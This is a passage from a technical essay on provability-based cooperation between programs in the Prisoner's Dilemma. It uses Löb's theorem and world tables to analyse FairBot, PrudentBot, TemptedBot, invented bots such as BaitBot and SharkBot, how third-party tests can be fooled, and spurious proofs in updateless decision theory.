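2. That proof is a finite list of lines, and PA can check it. PA can also read FairBot's code, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates.
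3. TemptedBot's search in PA has no length limit, so it finds this proof, and TemptedBot defects.
4. FairBot has therefore found a proof of a false statement, which is impossible if its proof system is sound. So FairBot defects.
5. Since FairBot defects, PA+1 has no proof that it cooperates, and TemptedBot defects as well.

This argument from verifiable cooperation also covers PrudentBot, which cooperates only after finding two proofs, both of which PA can check.

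PA can't prove in this way that TemptedBot itself cooperates, because its cooperation depends partly on a proof search in PA failing. This lets two TemptedBots get past step 1 and cooperate.

### Looking for a FairBot that cooperates

*Yet More Modal Combat* lists "some fairbots" among the opponents that TemptedBot cooperates with. It treats FairBot as a TemptedBot whose weak system is too weak to prove anything, so step 1 never applies. It then considers a match between two TemptedBots, possibly with different systems. If each one's strong system can prove that the other's weak system finds nothing, step 1 can be ignored for both, and they cooperate by Löb's theorem, as two FairBots would. A FairBot with a strong enough proof system should therefore cooperate with TemptedBot.

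The reduction is valid, but no sound FairBot can meet its condition. FairBot's system would have to prove that PA has no proof of FairBot's cooperation. If FairBot then cooperated, PA would have such a proof, so FairBot's system would have proved something false. A stronger system doesn't help, because the argument from verifiable cooperation requires only that FairBot's system is sound and that PA can check its proofs, and PA can check a proof in PA+1 or PA+2 as easily as one of its own.

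| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot in PA+1 against TemptedBot | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| TemptedBot against FairBot in PA+1 | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot in PA+2 against TemptedBot | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| TemptedBot against FairBot in PA+2 | D | D | D | D | D | D |

A stronger system only delays FairBot's switch to D.

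One commenter came close to this, arguing that if TemptedBot cooperates with a FairBot, that FairBot's system must prove that TemptedBot's weak system has no proof of FairBot's cooperation, and so must prove the weak system consistent. The commenter saw two options, which were to repair the definition with something like PrudentBot's extra condition or to accept the loss of cooperation with "weak" FairBots. The commenter disliked the second, which "seems like we've just gone too far with defecting against people who obviously cooperate". But the same reasoning rules out cooperation with strong FairBots too, because their systems would have to prove a statement that is false whenever they cooperate.

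Choosing a weaker system for step 1 doesn't help much either. The post suggests a form of Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axiom. That system can still reproduce any finite calculation, so it can check FairBot's proof. To keep the bot from defecting against FairBot, step 1 would have to use something that can't follow a long calculation, such as a search with a length limit, which the post mentions in a final note.

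Some bots that resemble FairBot do cooperate with TemptedBot. The matching bot from the previous section defects if PA proves a contradiction, and otherwise cooperates if PA proves that the two moves will match.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bot against TemptedBot | D | C | C | C | C |
| TemptedBot against matching bot | D | C | C | C | C |

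The matching bot succeeds here because it defects at world 0, which is also why it failed with FairBot. TemptedBot cooperates only with opponents that defect at world 0, while FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only with opponents that cooperate at every world, including world 0. Since a modal agent makes the same move against every opponent at world 0, **no modal agent can reach mutual cooperation with both TemptedBot and FairBot**. At present, very few bots reach mutual cooperation with TemptedBot.

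The club also admits fewer bots than the post suggests. The post says that the two TemptedBots need not use the same systems, and that its conditions should hold for most sensible choices. But suppose one uses PA and PA+1 while the other uses PA+1 and PA+2.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TemptedBot (PA, PA+1) against TemptedBot (PA+1, PA+2) | D | C | D | D | D |
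| TemptedBot (PA+1, PA+2) against TemptedBot (PA, PA+1) | D | D | D | D | D |

If the lower bot cooperated, PA+1 could prove it, because that cooperation would depend on a failed search in PA, and PA+1 can prove that the search fails. The higher bot would find this proof at step 1 and defect, so the lower bot's proof that the higher bot cooperates would be false. Giving the lower bot a stronger system for step 2 doesn't help, because the higher bot would still defect at step 1. The same argument applies to any two systems in the tower PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Two TemptedBots cooperate if they use the same weak system and each one's strong system is higher in the tower. Otherwise they defect. Two FairBots with different systems don't have this problem.

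### An opponent that lays bait

FairBot never really offers TemptedBot a free gain, since its cooperation would disappear as soon as TemptedBot tried to exploit it. An opponent could do the opposite and cooperate precisely with those who exploit it. BaitBot is a bot made up to illustrate this, and its results come from working out the tables below, not from a published source. BaitBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it:

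BaitBot(X) ↔ □¬X(BaitBot)

The published bot most similar to it is CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) define in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They also define its mirror image, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which is FairBot with a limit on proof length. Without limits on proof length, the bots compare as follows.

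| Bot | Searches for a PA proof that the opponent | If it finds one | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | C | D |
| CUPOD | defects | D | C |
| BaitBot | defects | C | D |

Critch and colleagues show that CUPOD never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. BaitBot searches for the same proof, but cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Whenever it cooperates, it has proved that it will get the sucker's payoff, so it can never reach mutual cooperation.

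At any world, BaitBot cooperates if its opponent defected at every lower world.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaitBot against DefectBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot against BaitBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| BaitBot against TemptedBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| TemptedBot against BaitBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| BaitBot against FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |
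| FairBot against BaitBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| BaitBot against PrudentBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against BaitBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| BaitBot against CooperateBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| CooperateBot against BaitBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| BaitBot against its own copy | C | D | D | D | D |

DefectBot gets 3, because PA easily proves that it defects. TemptedBot also gets 3, though the proof is less obvious. TemptedBot defects at step 1 if PA proves that BaitBot cooperates, and BaitBot cooperates if PA proves that TemptedBot defects. These two conditionals have the same form as the ones for two FairBots, with "TemptedBot defects" in place of one bot's cooperation. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, PA proves that BaitBot cooperates and TemptedBot defects. TemptedBot therefore gets 3 points and BaitBot gets 0, whereas two FairBots get 2 each.

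FairBot and PrudentBot defect against BaitBot but get only 1 point each, two fewer than DefectBot gets for the same move. BaitBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. FairBot and PrudentBot defect only because their own proof searches fail, and PA can't prove that either of them defects, since both cooperate at world 0. BaitBot therefore finds no proof and defects.

CUPOD rewards exactly the opposite group. Without a length limit, its matches go like this:

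| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPOD against DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| CUPOD against FairBot | D | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against CUPOD | C | D | D | D | D |
| CUPOD against TemptedBot | D | D | C | C | C |
| TemptedBot against CUPOD | D | C | D | D | D |

FairBot gets 3 from CUPOD even though it has no rule for exploiting opponents, while DefectBot gets nothing extra. CUPOD's cooperation depends on a failed search, so FairBot can't prove that CUPOD will cooperate. FairBot therefore defects, and CUPOD cooperates because it can't prove that FairBot will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that versions of the two bots with the same limit on proof length reach this outcome at every limit, for a proof system that treats the two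 moves symmetrically. Critch and colleagues had left the outcome as an open problem in their paper. TemptedBot gets 3 from both CUPOD and BaitBot.

### A BaitBot with a stronger proof system

If PA can't prove that PrudentBot defects, a stronger system might. A BaitBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates at a world if its opponent defected at every lower world, ignoring world 0. One that searches in PA+2 ignores worlds 0 and 1. Both still cooperate with DefectBot at every world, which matters for PrudentBot's sanity check.

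| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaitBot in PA+1 against PrudentBot | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against BaitBot in PA+1 | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| BaitBot in PA+2 against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against BaitBot in PA+2 | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| BaitBot in PA+2 against FairBot | C | C | C | D | D | D |
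| FairBot against BaitBot in PA+2 | C | C | C | C | D | D |

PrudentBot exploits the BaitBot that searches for proofs in PA+2. BaitBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's sanity check and PrudentBot defects. Proving that the check fails requires PA+2, so this BaitBot can prove that PrudentBot defects. It then cooperates and gets 0. The BaitBot that searches in PA+1 cannot find this proof.

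The extra strength doesn't help against FairBot, and neither would any further increase. Suppose that a BaitBot in some sound system did cooperate with FairBot. It would have found a proof that FairBot defects. PA could verify that proof and so prove that BaitBot cooperates. FairBot would find PA's proof and cooperate, so BaitBot would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. This is the argument from verifiable cooperation again, with FairBot as the bot that reacts. FairBot can't exploit any sound BaitBot because it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. PrudentBot can, because its sanity check gives it a separate reason to defect, which remains even when BaitBot's cooperation is provable.

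### Provable cooperation and unconditional cooperation

In step 1, TemptedBot defects if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. This works against CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally. But a proof that an opponent cooperates doesn't show that the cooperation is unconditional. FairBot's cooperation, for example, is always provable when it happens, yet it is always conditional.

A proof about the opponent applies to the actual match, in which TemptedBot's code already fixes TemptedBot's move. CooperateBot would cooperate whatever that code was, but FairBot would cooperate only if the code led TemptedBot to cooperate. A rule that makes TemptedBot defect once it proves that FairBot cooperates therefore makes that proof impossible. By Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues, a rank-0 bot can't detect this difference between the two opponents.

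An opponent can be worth exploiting even if its cooperation is conditional. BaitBot defects against CooperateBot and FairBot, but defecting against it is still right for a bot whose defection BaitBot can prove. A better test than unconditional cooperation comes from the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, which define a "rock" as a bot that cooperates even when there is a proof that you are going to defect. CooperateBot and BaitBot are rocks, and FairBot is not.

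One commenter there tried to build a bot, SharkBot, around it. SharkBot uses James Payor's version of FairBot's condition, except that it defects if PA proves that the opponent cooperates even though there is a proof that SharkBot defects. Its inventor was fairly sure that it would exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot and with itself. Others liked the idea but expected trouble from translating it directly into searches in PA, and that translation causes worse problems than lost cooperation.

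| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharkBot against CooperateBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| SharkBot against its own copy | D | D | D | D | D |
| SharkBot against FairBot | D | D | C | C | C |
| FairBot against SharkBot | C | D | D | D | D |

SharkBot cooperates with FairBot while FairBot defects, so SharkBot gets 0. Because of the exception, SharkBot cooperates only if a search fails, and PA can't prove that the search will fail. FairBot therefore finds no proof that SharkBot cooperates, and defects. But PA still proves the statement that Payor's condition requires, "if there is a proof that SharkBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates", because that is FairBot's definition. SharkBot therefore cooperates. Payor's condition is safe on its own because it is equivalent to FairBot's, but the two are no longer equivalent once the exception is added.

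A designer who adds a rule for exploiting rocks should therefore keep a direct search for a proof that the opponent cooperates, as PrudentBot and TemptedBot do.

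## How tests on a third party are fooled

PrudentBot's second search concerns how its opponent would play against DefectBot, in a match that never takes place. An opponent that reads source code can tell DefectBot from PrudentBot, so it can behave differently in the test and in the real match. How much harm this does depends on what else the testing bot requires before it cooperates.

### JustBot

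Barasz and colleagues describe a bot that relies on a third party alone. JustBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

JustBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)

JustBot contains FairBot's code as fixed text and never considers how X treats JustBot. A "FairBot-only bot" can exploit JustBot by cooperating if its opponent's source code is identical to FairBot's and defecting otherwise.

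1. Comparing two given texts is a finite calculation, so PA proves that the FairBot-only bot cooperates with FairBot.
2. JustBot finds this proof and cooperates.
3. JustBot's code differs from FairBot's, so the FairBot-only bot defects.

JustBot gets 0 and its opponent gets 3. FairBot gets 2 from the same opponent, because the proof it finds concerns its own match.

But no modal agent can exploit JustBot. FairBot's rule is FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot), which has the same right-hand side as JustBot's. The two bots run the same search, so they make the same move against every opponent, and PA can prove that they do. Barasz and colleagues call such bots *behaviorally equivalent*. Their Theorem 4.8 states that a modal agent makes the same move against any two behaviorally equivalent opponents.

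The proof follows from the definition of a modal agent. Such an agent M decides its move against Y by applying a fixed formula to a list of statements: Y cooperates with M, Y cooperates with the first of the simpler agents that M's definition mentions, and so on. If Z is behaviorally equivalent to Y, PA proves that each statement about Y is true exactly when the matching statement about Z is, so swapping them can't change the formula's value. The equivalence must be provable, not just true, because the formula contains these statements only inside boxes.

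Suppose that JustBot cooperates with a modal agent M. Then PA proves that M cooperates with FairBot, so M does. By the theorem, M makes the same move against JustBot, so it cooperates with JustBot too. This argument doesn't apply to the FairBot-only bot, because that bot responds to its opponent's text, as CliqueBot does. A designer who tested JustBot only against modal agents would see it get the same result as FairBot in every match and would see no sign of the weakness.

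JustBot has even this limited safety only because the third party in its test happens to behave just as JustBot does. In the comments on *Is there only one FairBot?*, a reader assumed from the name that JustBot was meant to test its opponents against CooperateBot. Such a bot, called the kindness tester here, would cooperate with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. TrollBot, a modal agent that Barasz and colleagues define, can exploit the kindness tester. TrollBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

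| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrollBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| Kindness tester against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| Kindness tester against TrollBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| TrollBot against kindness tester | C | C | D | D | D |

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and passes the kindness tester's test. The tester doesn't cooperate with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it in the real match and gets 3.

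Barasz and colleagues write that one should not expect to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot "arising naturally". That is reasonable for programs written for an ordinary purpose, but less reassuring in a contest where entrants can read a bot's code before submitting their own, since these programs take only a few lines.

### A disguise that gets past PrudentBot

On its own, PrudentBot's check would be even worse than JustBot's, because DefectBot passes it by defecting against DefectBot. PrudentBot is safe because it also searches for a PA proof that the opponent cooperates *with PrudentBot*. The FairBot-only bot defects against PrudentBot, so no such proof exists. PrudentBot therefore defects too, and both get 1.

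An opponent can still get past the check without defecting in the real match. For example, a disguised CooperateBot defects if its opponent's code is exactly DefectBot's and cooperates with everything else. It isn't a modal agent, because it compares text, but PA can prove what each of its moves is by carrying out the comparison, so its rows in the table are constant.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
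|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised CooperateBot against DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| Disguised CooperateBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against disguised CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C |

The disguise lowers PrudentBot's payoff from 3 to 2 and raises its opponent's from 0 to 2. An author who expects to meet PrudentBot therefore has a reason to use the disguise, although submitting FairBot would earn the same 2 with less risk against other bots.

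An opponent can keep up the disguise even if PrudentBot's author rewords the DefectBot used in the check. It can read PrudentBot's code, find the new wording and make an exception for it, or it can defect against any program that visibly ignores its input. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggests replacing the check with the condition that the opponent "doesn't cooperate with every bot". This would make the disguise easier, since defecting against any one program would be enough.

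The check can also go wrong in the other direction. Take a bot that cooperates with DefectBot's exact code and otherwise follows FairBot's rule.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot with the exception against DefectBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot with the exception | C | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot with the exception against PrudentBot | C | C | C | D | D |

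This opponent would have cooperated with PrudentBot if PrudentBot had cooperated with it. PrudentBot mistakes it for an unconditional cooperator, so both get 1 instead of 2. PrudentBot loses one point from each kind of mistake, but neither can leave it with 0, because a wrong answer about DefectBot doesn't affect the proof about PrudentBot's own match.

### Probes for niceness

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post from August 2026, tries third-party tests on programs that simulate their opponents. Its main example is EpsilonGroundedFairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent against itself and copies the result. The random exit prevents the endless simulation that defeats simpler copying bots. When two copies meet, they make 1/ε calls on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. However, the random exit also gives EpsilonGroundedFairBot the sucker's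 payoff against DefectBot with probability ε. The method also works badly with more players, because a program that simulates n opponents makes n(1−ε) further calls on average. When n is 2 or more and ε is small, the calls multiply faster than the exits stop them.

The post therefore proposes a property that a bot could test without nested simulations. A program is *nice* if it won't try to exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. A bot that cooperates with nice programs and defects against all others would itself be nice, so a population of such bots ought to cooperate.

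The first attempt, NiceProbeSimulator, runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. EpsilonGroundedFairBot passes this test after two nested calls. AntiNiceProbeSimulator defeats NiceProbeSimulator by running its own opponent with an empty value in place of a player. It copies the move that run returns, or defects if the run crashes. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so AntiNiceProbeSimulator cooperates in the test. In the real match, the simulated NiceProbeSimulator crashes when it tries to run the empty value as a program, so AntiNiceProbeSimulator defects and gets 3.

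The post concludes that patching against this trick is pointless, because an opponent can always recognise a test against a naive strategy (one that doesn't look at its opponent). DefectBot is also naive, so the conclusion applies equally to PrudentBot's check. Unlike PrudentBot, however, NiceProbeSimulator has no other protection.

Using CooperateBot as the third party creates another problem. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so a bot using this niceness probe would count PrudentBot as an exploiter and defect against it. A bot can't get the payoff of 3 from exploiting CooperateBot and also satisfy opponents that cooperate only with bots that cooperate with CooperateBot.

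The second attempt, NiceProbeInspector, edits the opponent's source code, replacing every call that runs the bot with the answer C. It then analyses the edited program and cooperates if that program can no longer return D. A nice program is supposed to defect only because a simulation has returned D, so without such results it should be unable to defect. EpsilonGroundedFairBot passes, since both of its branches now return C. The analysis is still a kind of proof, but an easy one, because the edit has removed the opponent's reasoning about the bot.

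AntiNiceProbeInspector exploits the edit. It runs its opponent against DefectBot, cooperates if the opponent cooperates there, and defects otherwise. The edit also replaces this call with C, so the edited program always cooperates and passes the test. In the real match, NiceProbeInspector defects against DefectBot, so AntiNiceProbeInspector defects and NiceProbeInspector gets 0.

The proposed repair narrows the definition of a nice program to one that cooperates with a program that it believes will cooperate *with it*. The edit now replaces only the calls in which the opponent runs the bot against the opponent itself. The call involving DefectBot stays as it is, so the analysis can't establish what it returns, and AntiNiceProbeInspector fails the test. The repaired probe also specifies which program the opponent is facing, so the analysis can rule out any branch for DefectBot in the opponent's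 code. The repair requires limits on how programs may be written, because an opponent could otherwise run a copy of the bot under another name, which the edit would miss.

Even if an author could enforce those limits, NiceProbeInspector would defect against its own copy. The copy edits and analyses its opponent but never runs it, so the edit finds no calls to replace. The analysis then can't determine what the copy will do, so both bots defect. One could extend the edit to also replace any analysis of a modified opponent with C. But then a hostile program could rewrite its opponent's code to "always defect", analyse that, and have the result replaced with C too. The post gives no rule for telling the two cases apart.

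The repaired probe can also be exploited. It establishes what the opponent would do after concluding that the bot cooperates, but the opponent may not reach that conclusion. The post's example is BudgetBot, a nice program that defects when its simulation takes too long.

### Niceness as a statement about proofs

A reply under the post connects it with *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, which appeared within two hours of it and contains what the reply calls "the provability version" of niceness. In that version, a player *betrays* its opponent if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates and the player defects anyway. A fair player defects if and only if it can't prove that its opponent won't betray it. Let P stand for "the bot cooperates" and Q for "its opponent cooperates". The opponent betrays the bot when □P holds and Q doesn't, so the rule is

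P ↔ □(□P → Q)

This is James Payor's rule, which *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presents as a "Payorian FairBot". Unlike NiceProbeInspector, it succeeds against its own copy. If a fair player has a proof that its opponent cooperates, it also has a proof that its opponent won't betray it, so it cooperates. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone. This argument also works inside PA, so each of two fair players proves that the other won't betray it, and both cooperate.

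The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem. A comment on *Modal fixpoint cooperation without Löb's theorem* gives the corresponding argument with possible worlds, for a bot that plays itself. Suppose the bot defects at some world. By its rule, it also defects at some lower world but cooperates at every world below that one. But by the same rule, defecting at that lower world requires another defection further down, which is a contradiction.

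The rule looked like a new kind of FairBot, but in July 2026 its creator published a follow-up post whose title says the "Payorian FairBot" "was just the original FairBot". *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* notes that proving the two definitions equivalent takes Löb's theorem. Only one direction needs it. The earlier argument that a bot following Payor's rule also follows FairBot's, P ↔ □Q, requires only that PA can check its own proofs. The other direction goes as follows.

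1. Suppose that a bot follows FairBot's rule and that PA proves □P → Q. To follow Payor's rule as well, the bot must cooperate.
2. By FairBot's rule, □P is equivalent to □□Q, so PA proves □□Q → Q.
3. PA also proves □Q → □□Q, so it proves □Q → Q.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q, and the bot cooperates.

If PA doesn't prove □P → Q, it doesn't prove Q either, and both rules lead to defection. Löb's theorem is needed to rule out the case in which two FairBots defect because neither can prove that the other will cooperate.

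Stating niceness in terms of proofs therefore removes the third party, along with the separate test that an opponent could recognise. The resulting bot is FairBot, so it can't be exploited and it cooperates with its copy, but it gets only 2 points from CooperateBot.

### Supposing that the bot provably defects

Payor's rule considers what the opponent would do if there were a proof that the bot cooperates. Two bots described earlier, from the comments on the March 2026 post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, also consider what the opponent would do if there were a proof that they defect. This would serve the same purpose as the check on DefectBot without using DefectBot's code, so a disguised CooperateBot would have no special match in which to behave differently.

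Reconstructed from their inventors' descriptions, the rules are:

- SharkBot: P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ ¬□(□¬P ∧ Q)
- Payor-style PrudentBot: P ↔ □((□P → Q) ∧ (□¬P → ¬Q))

The first half of SharkBot's rule is Payor's, and the second half is its exception for exploiting rocks.

The disguise doesn't fool SharkBot. The disguised CooperateBot cooperates with SharkBot at every world, as the plain one does, so SharkBot defects and gets 3, while PrudentBot gets 2. But FairBot still exploits SharkBot, as the world table showed, because SharkBot's cooperation depends on a failed search.

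A close variant of SharkBot replaces the second half with ¬□(□¬P → Q), so that it defects if PA proves "if there is a proof that the bot defects, the opponent cooperates". Its rows against CooperateBot, FairBot and its own copy are the same as SharkBot's, so FairBot exploits it too, even though the new condition may seem to express the idea better.

The Payor-style PrudentBot doesn't need any search to fail, and it never gets the sucker's payoff. It achieves this by never cooperating at all.

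| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payor-style PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| Payor-style PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| Payor-style PrudentBot against FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against Payor-style PrudentBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| Payor-style PrudentBot against its own copy | C | D | D | D | D |

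At world 0, both "the bot cooperates" and "the bot defects" count as provable. The first clause therefore requires the opponent to cooperate, and the second requires it to defect. No opponent can do both, so the outer box fails from world 1 onwards.

The bot's inventor had doubts from the start, because the second supposition looked "suspiciously like" running the opponent against DefectBot. The inventor hoped that it was different because the simulated opponent would still see the bot's real code, together with an assumed proof about its move. A later comment reports a worse and apparently "fatal" problem. The Payor-style PrudentBot would need the assumption that PA is consistent to hold *inside* the world where it simulates FairBot, so assuming it from the outside doesn't help.

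The diagnosis is right but too narrow, because the problem isn't limited to FairBot. If both clauses hold, PA can't prove both P and ¬P, so PA is consistent. A proof of both clauses in PA would therefore also prove PA's consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is possible only if PA is inconsistent. The bot's rule reduces to P ↔ □⊥, whatever the opponent does.

PrudentBot's remedy is to require a proof in PA+1 for the second clause, but here that makes the clause hold for every opponent. This leaves only Payor's rule, which is the same as FairBot's. The bot is therefore FairBot under PA+1 and never cooperates under the other proof system.

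A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* helps to explain why such different ideas keep ending up in the same few places. It considers rank-0 bots whose formulas never put one box inside another, and finds only four unexploitable ones, apart from differences in wording:

| Rule | When the bot cooperates |
|---|---|
| P ↔ ⊥ | Never (DefectBot) |
| P ↔ □⊥ | Only if PA is inconsistent |
| P ↔ □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | If PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates |
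| P ↔ □Q | If PA proves that the opponent cooperates (FairBot) |

Only the last cooperates with a copy of itself. The Payor-style PrudentBot is written with nested boxes, but it reduces to the second rule, and its PA+1 version reduces to the fourth.

Deeper nesting allows more bots, but not the intended one. SharkBot and the Payor-style PrudentBot consider only the opponent's move in their own match, so both have rank 0. By Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues, no rank 0 bot can reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Changing the consistency assumptions can't help, because the theorem covers every formula built this way.

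The inventor of the Payor-style PrudentBot has since stopped writing formulas and wants to start from an algorithm. In the proposed bot, a "quant" would search for a report on what the opponent will do after each of the bot's possible moves, and a "manager" would cooperate only if, according to the report, the opponent will match whichever move the bot makes. If the quant searches proofs in random order and returns the first report it finds, an inconsistent proof system could yield any report. Proving what the manager will do, regardless of the order, therefore again requires assuming that the proof system is consistent.

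## Checking one's own proofs before acting on them

An older design, which we can call a payoff prover, considers each of its possible moves and looks for a payoff u such that PA proves "if the bot makes this move, it gets u". It then makes the move with the highest payoff it found. It has no rule about cooperation, but it ought to exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with its own copy because those moves give it the highest payoffs.

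The bot is a fixed program facing another fixed program, so it makes only one of its two moves, and the other is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call reasoning about such cases "counterpossible" in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if PA proves that the bot won't make a move, it also proves that the move would earn 0, that it would earn 3, and that it would have any other consequence. A proof of "if A, then B" that works only because A is false is a *spurious proof*.

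### The choice between 5 and 10

In the standard example, which has no opponent, a bot can take 5 or take 10, and it knows the rule that determines its payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the bot can end up with 5. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy by asking what would follow if its algorithm always followed that policy.) Suppose that, for each action, the bot tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and stops at the first one it can prove it would get. It tries 5 first for taking 5, and 0 first for taking 10.

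1. PA proves "if the bot takes 5, it gets 5" from the payment rule alone, and the bot finds this proof.
2. Suppose that PA proves that the bot takes 5. Then PA proves that it doesn't take 10, and so proves "if the bot takes 10, it gets 0".
3. The bot tries 0 first, so it finds this spurious proof and never gets as far as "if the bot takes 10, it gets 10".
4. The bot compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
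5. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, so it proves "if PA proves that the bot takes 5, then the bot takes 5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the bot takes 5.

PA is sound, so the bot really does take 5. Every proof it used is valid and every statement it relied on is true.

The argument works only if PA can prove which proof the bot will find first. As Benson-Tilsen points out, the argument can't work for every bot, because a parallel argument would then prove that the same bot takes 10.

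The order in this example looks contrived, but *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows how the problem can arise by accident. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a danger. The bot in the post receives a proof from a separate search program, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. The search program looks only for a proof that taking 5 earns 5 and that not taking it earns at most 5. If such a proof exists, the bot takes 5, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem the proof does exist, so checking that proofs are valid doesn't protect the bot.

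Suppose that the payment rule runs a long calculation before paying out the 10. A genuine proof that the other choice earns 10 must work through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. A designer who sensibly starts with the moves likely to have short proofs may therefore get the spurious one. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, the same bot would make the right choice for the wrong reason, so a test on that case would not reveal the flaw.

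### Defecting against a willing copy

When a payoff prover plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its exact copy, PA proves that the two make the same move, so it proves "if the bot cooperates, it gets 2" and "if the bot defects, it gets 1". This is the choice between 5 and 10 with smaller numbers. Suppose the bot first tries the payoff 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If PA proves that the bot defects, PA also proves "if the bot cooperates, it gets 0". The bot finds that proof, compares 0 with 1, and defects. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the bot defects.

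Both bots get 1, even though the copy would have cooperated if the bot had.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov's remedy was to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", as he puts it in a comment on a 2011 post by Slepnev. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls this playing chicken with the universe. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting chicken bot works as follows:

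1. If PA proves that the bot doesn't defect, defect.
2. If PA proves that the bot doesn't cooperate, cooperate.
3. For each move, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if the bot makes this move, it gets u". If there is no such payoff for one of the moves, defect.
4. Make the move with the higher payoff.

Slepnev's original has no fallback action in step 3, only the instruction to "break down and cry". Defecting is the safe choice here.

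The first two steps never fire if PA is sound. If step 1 fired, the bot would defect even though PA had proved that it doesn't, so PA would have proved something false. The same argument applies to step 2.

This is enough to block the spurious proofs. Suppose that the bot is playing its copy and PA proves "if the bot cooperates, it gets 0". PA also proves that if the bot cooperates, it gets 2. PA would then prove that the bot doesn't cooperate, which would trigger step 2, and that can't happen. So the bot can prove only the right payoffs, 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and it cooperates. Slepnev proves the result for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to leave a second box behind, and notes that it carries over to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs.

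Slepnev first wrote that if a check fired, PA would be inconsistent, but changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader objected. Commenters then worked out that the first check can fire only if PA is inconsistent, and the second only if PA+1 is.

These two cases are worlds 0 and 1 of a world table. We can build this table because the bot can be translated into a modal agent. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation, which lists every possible combination of answers to the bot's finitely many proof searches, keeps the combinations that lead to a given move, and joins them with "or". The tables and scores from here on come from applying this method, not from a published source.

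| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken bot against its own copy | D | C | C | C | C |
| Chicken bot against CooperateBot | D | C | D | D | D |
| Chicken bot against DefectBot | D | C | D | D | D |

The chicken bot is also unexploitable. PA proves that defecting earns 1 or 3, so a proof of any other payoff for defecting would imply that the bot doesn't defect, which would trigger step 1. The bot therefore cooperates only if it has proved that cooperating earns more than 1. Cooperating earns more than 1 only if the opponent also cooperates, in which case the bot gets 2.

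Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the bot seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether a bot that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

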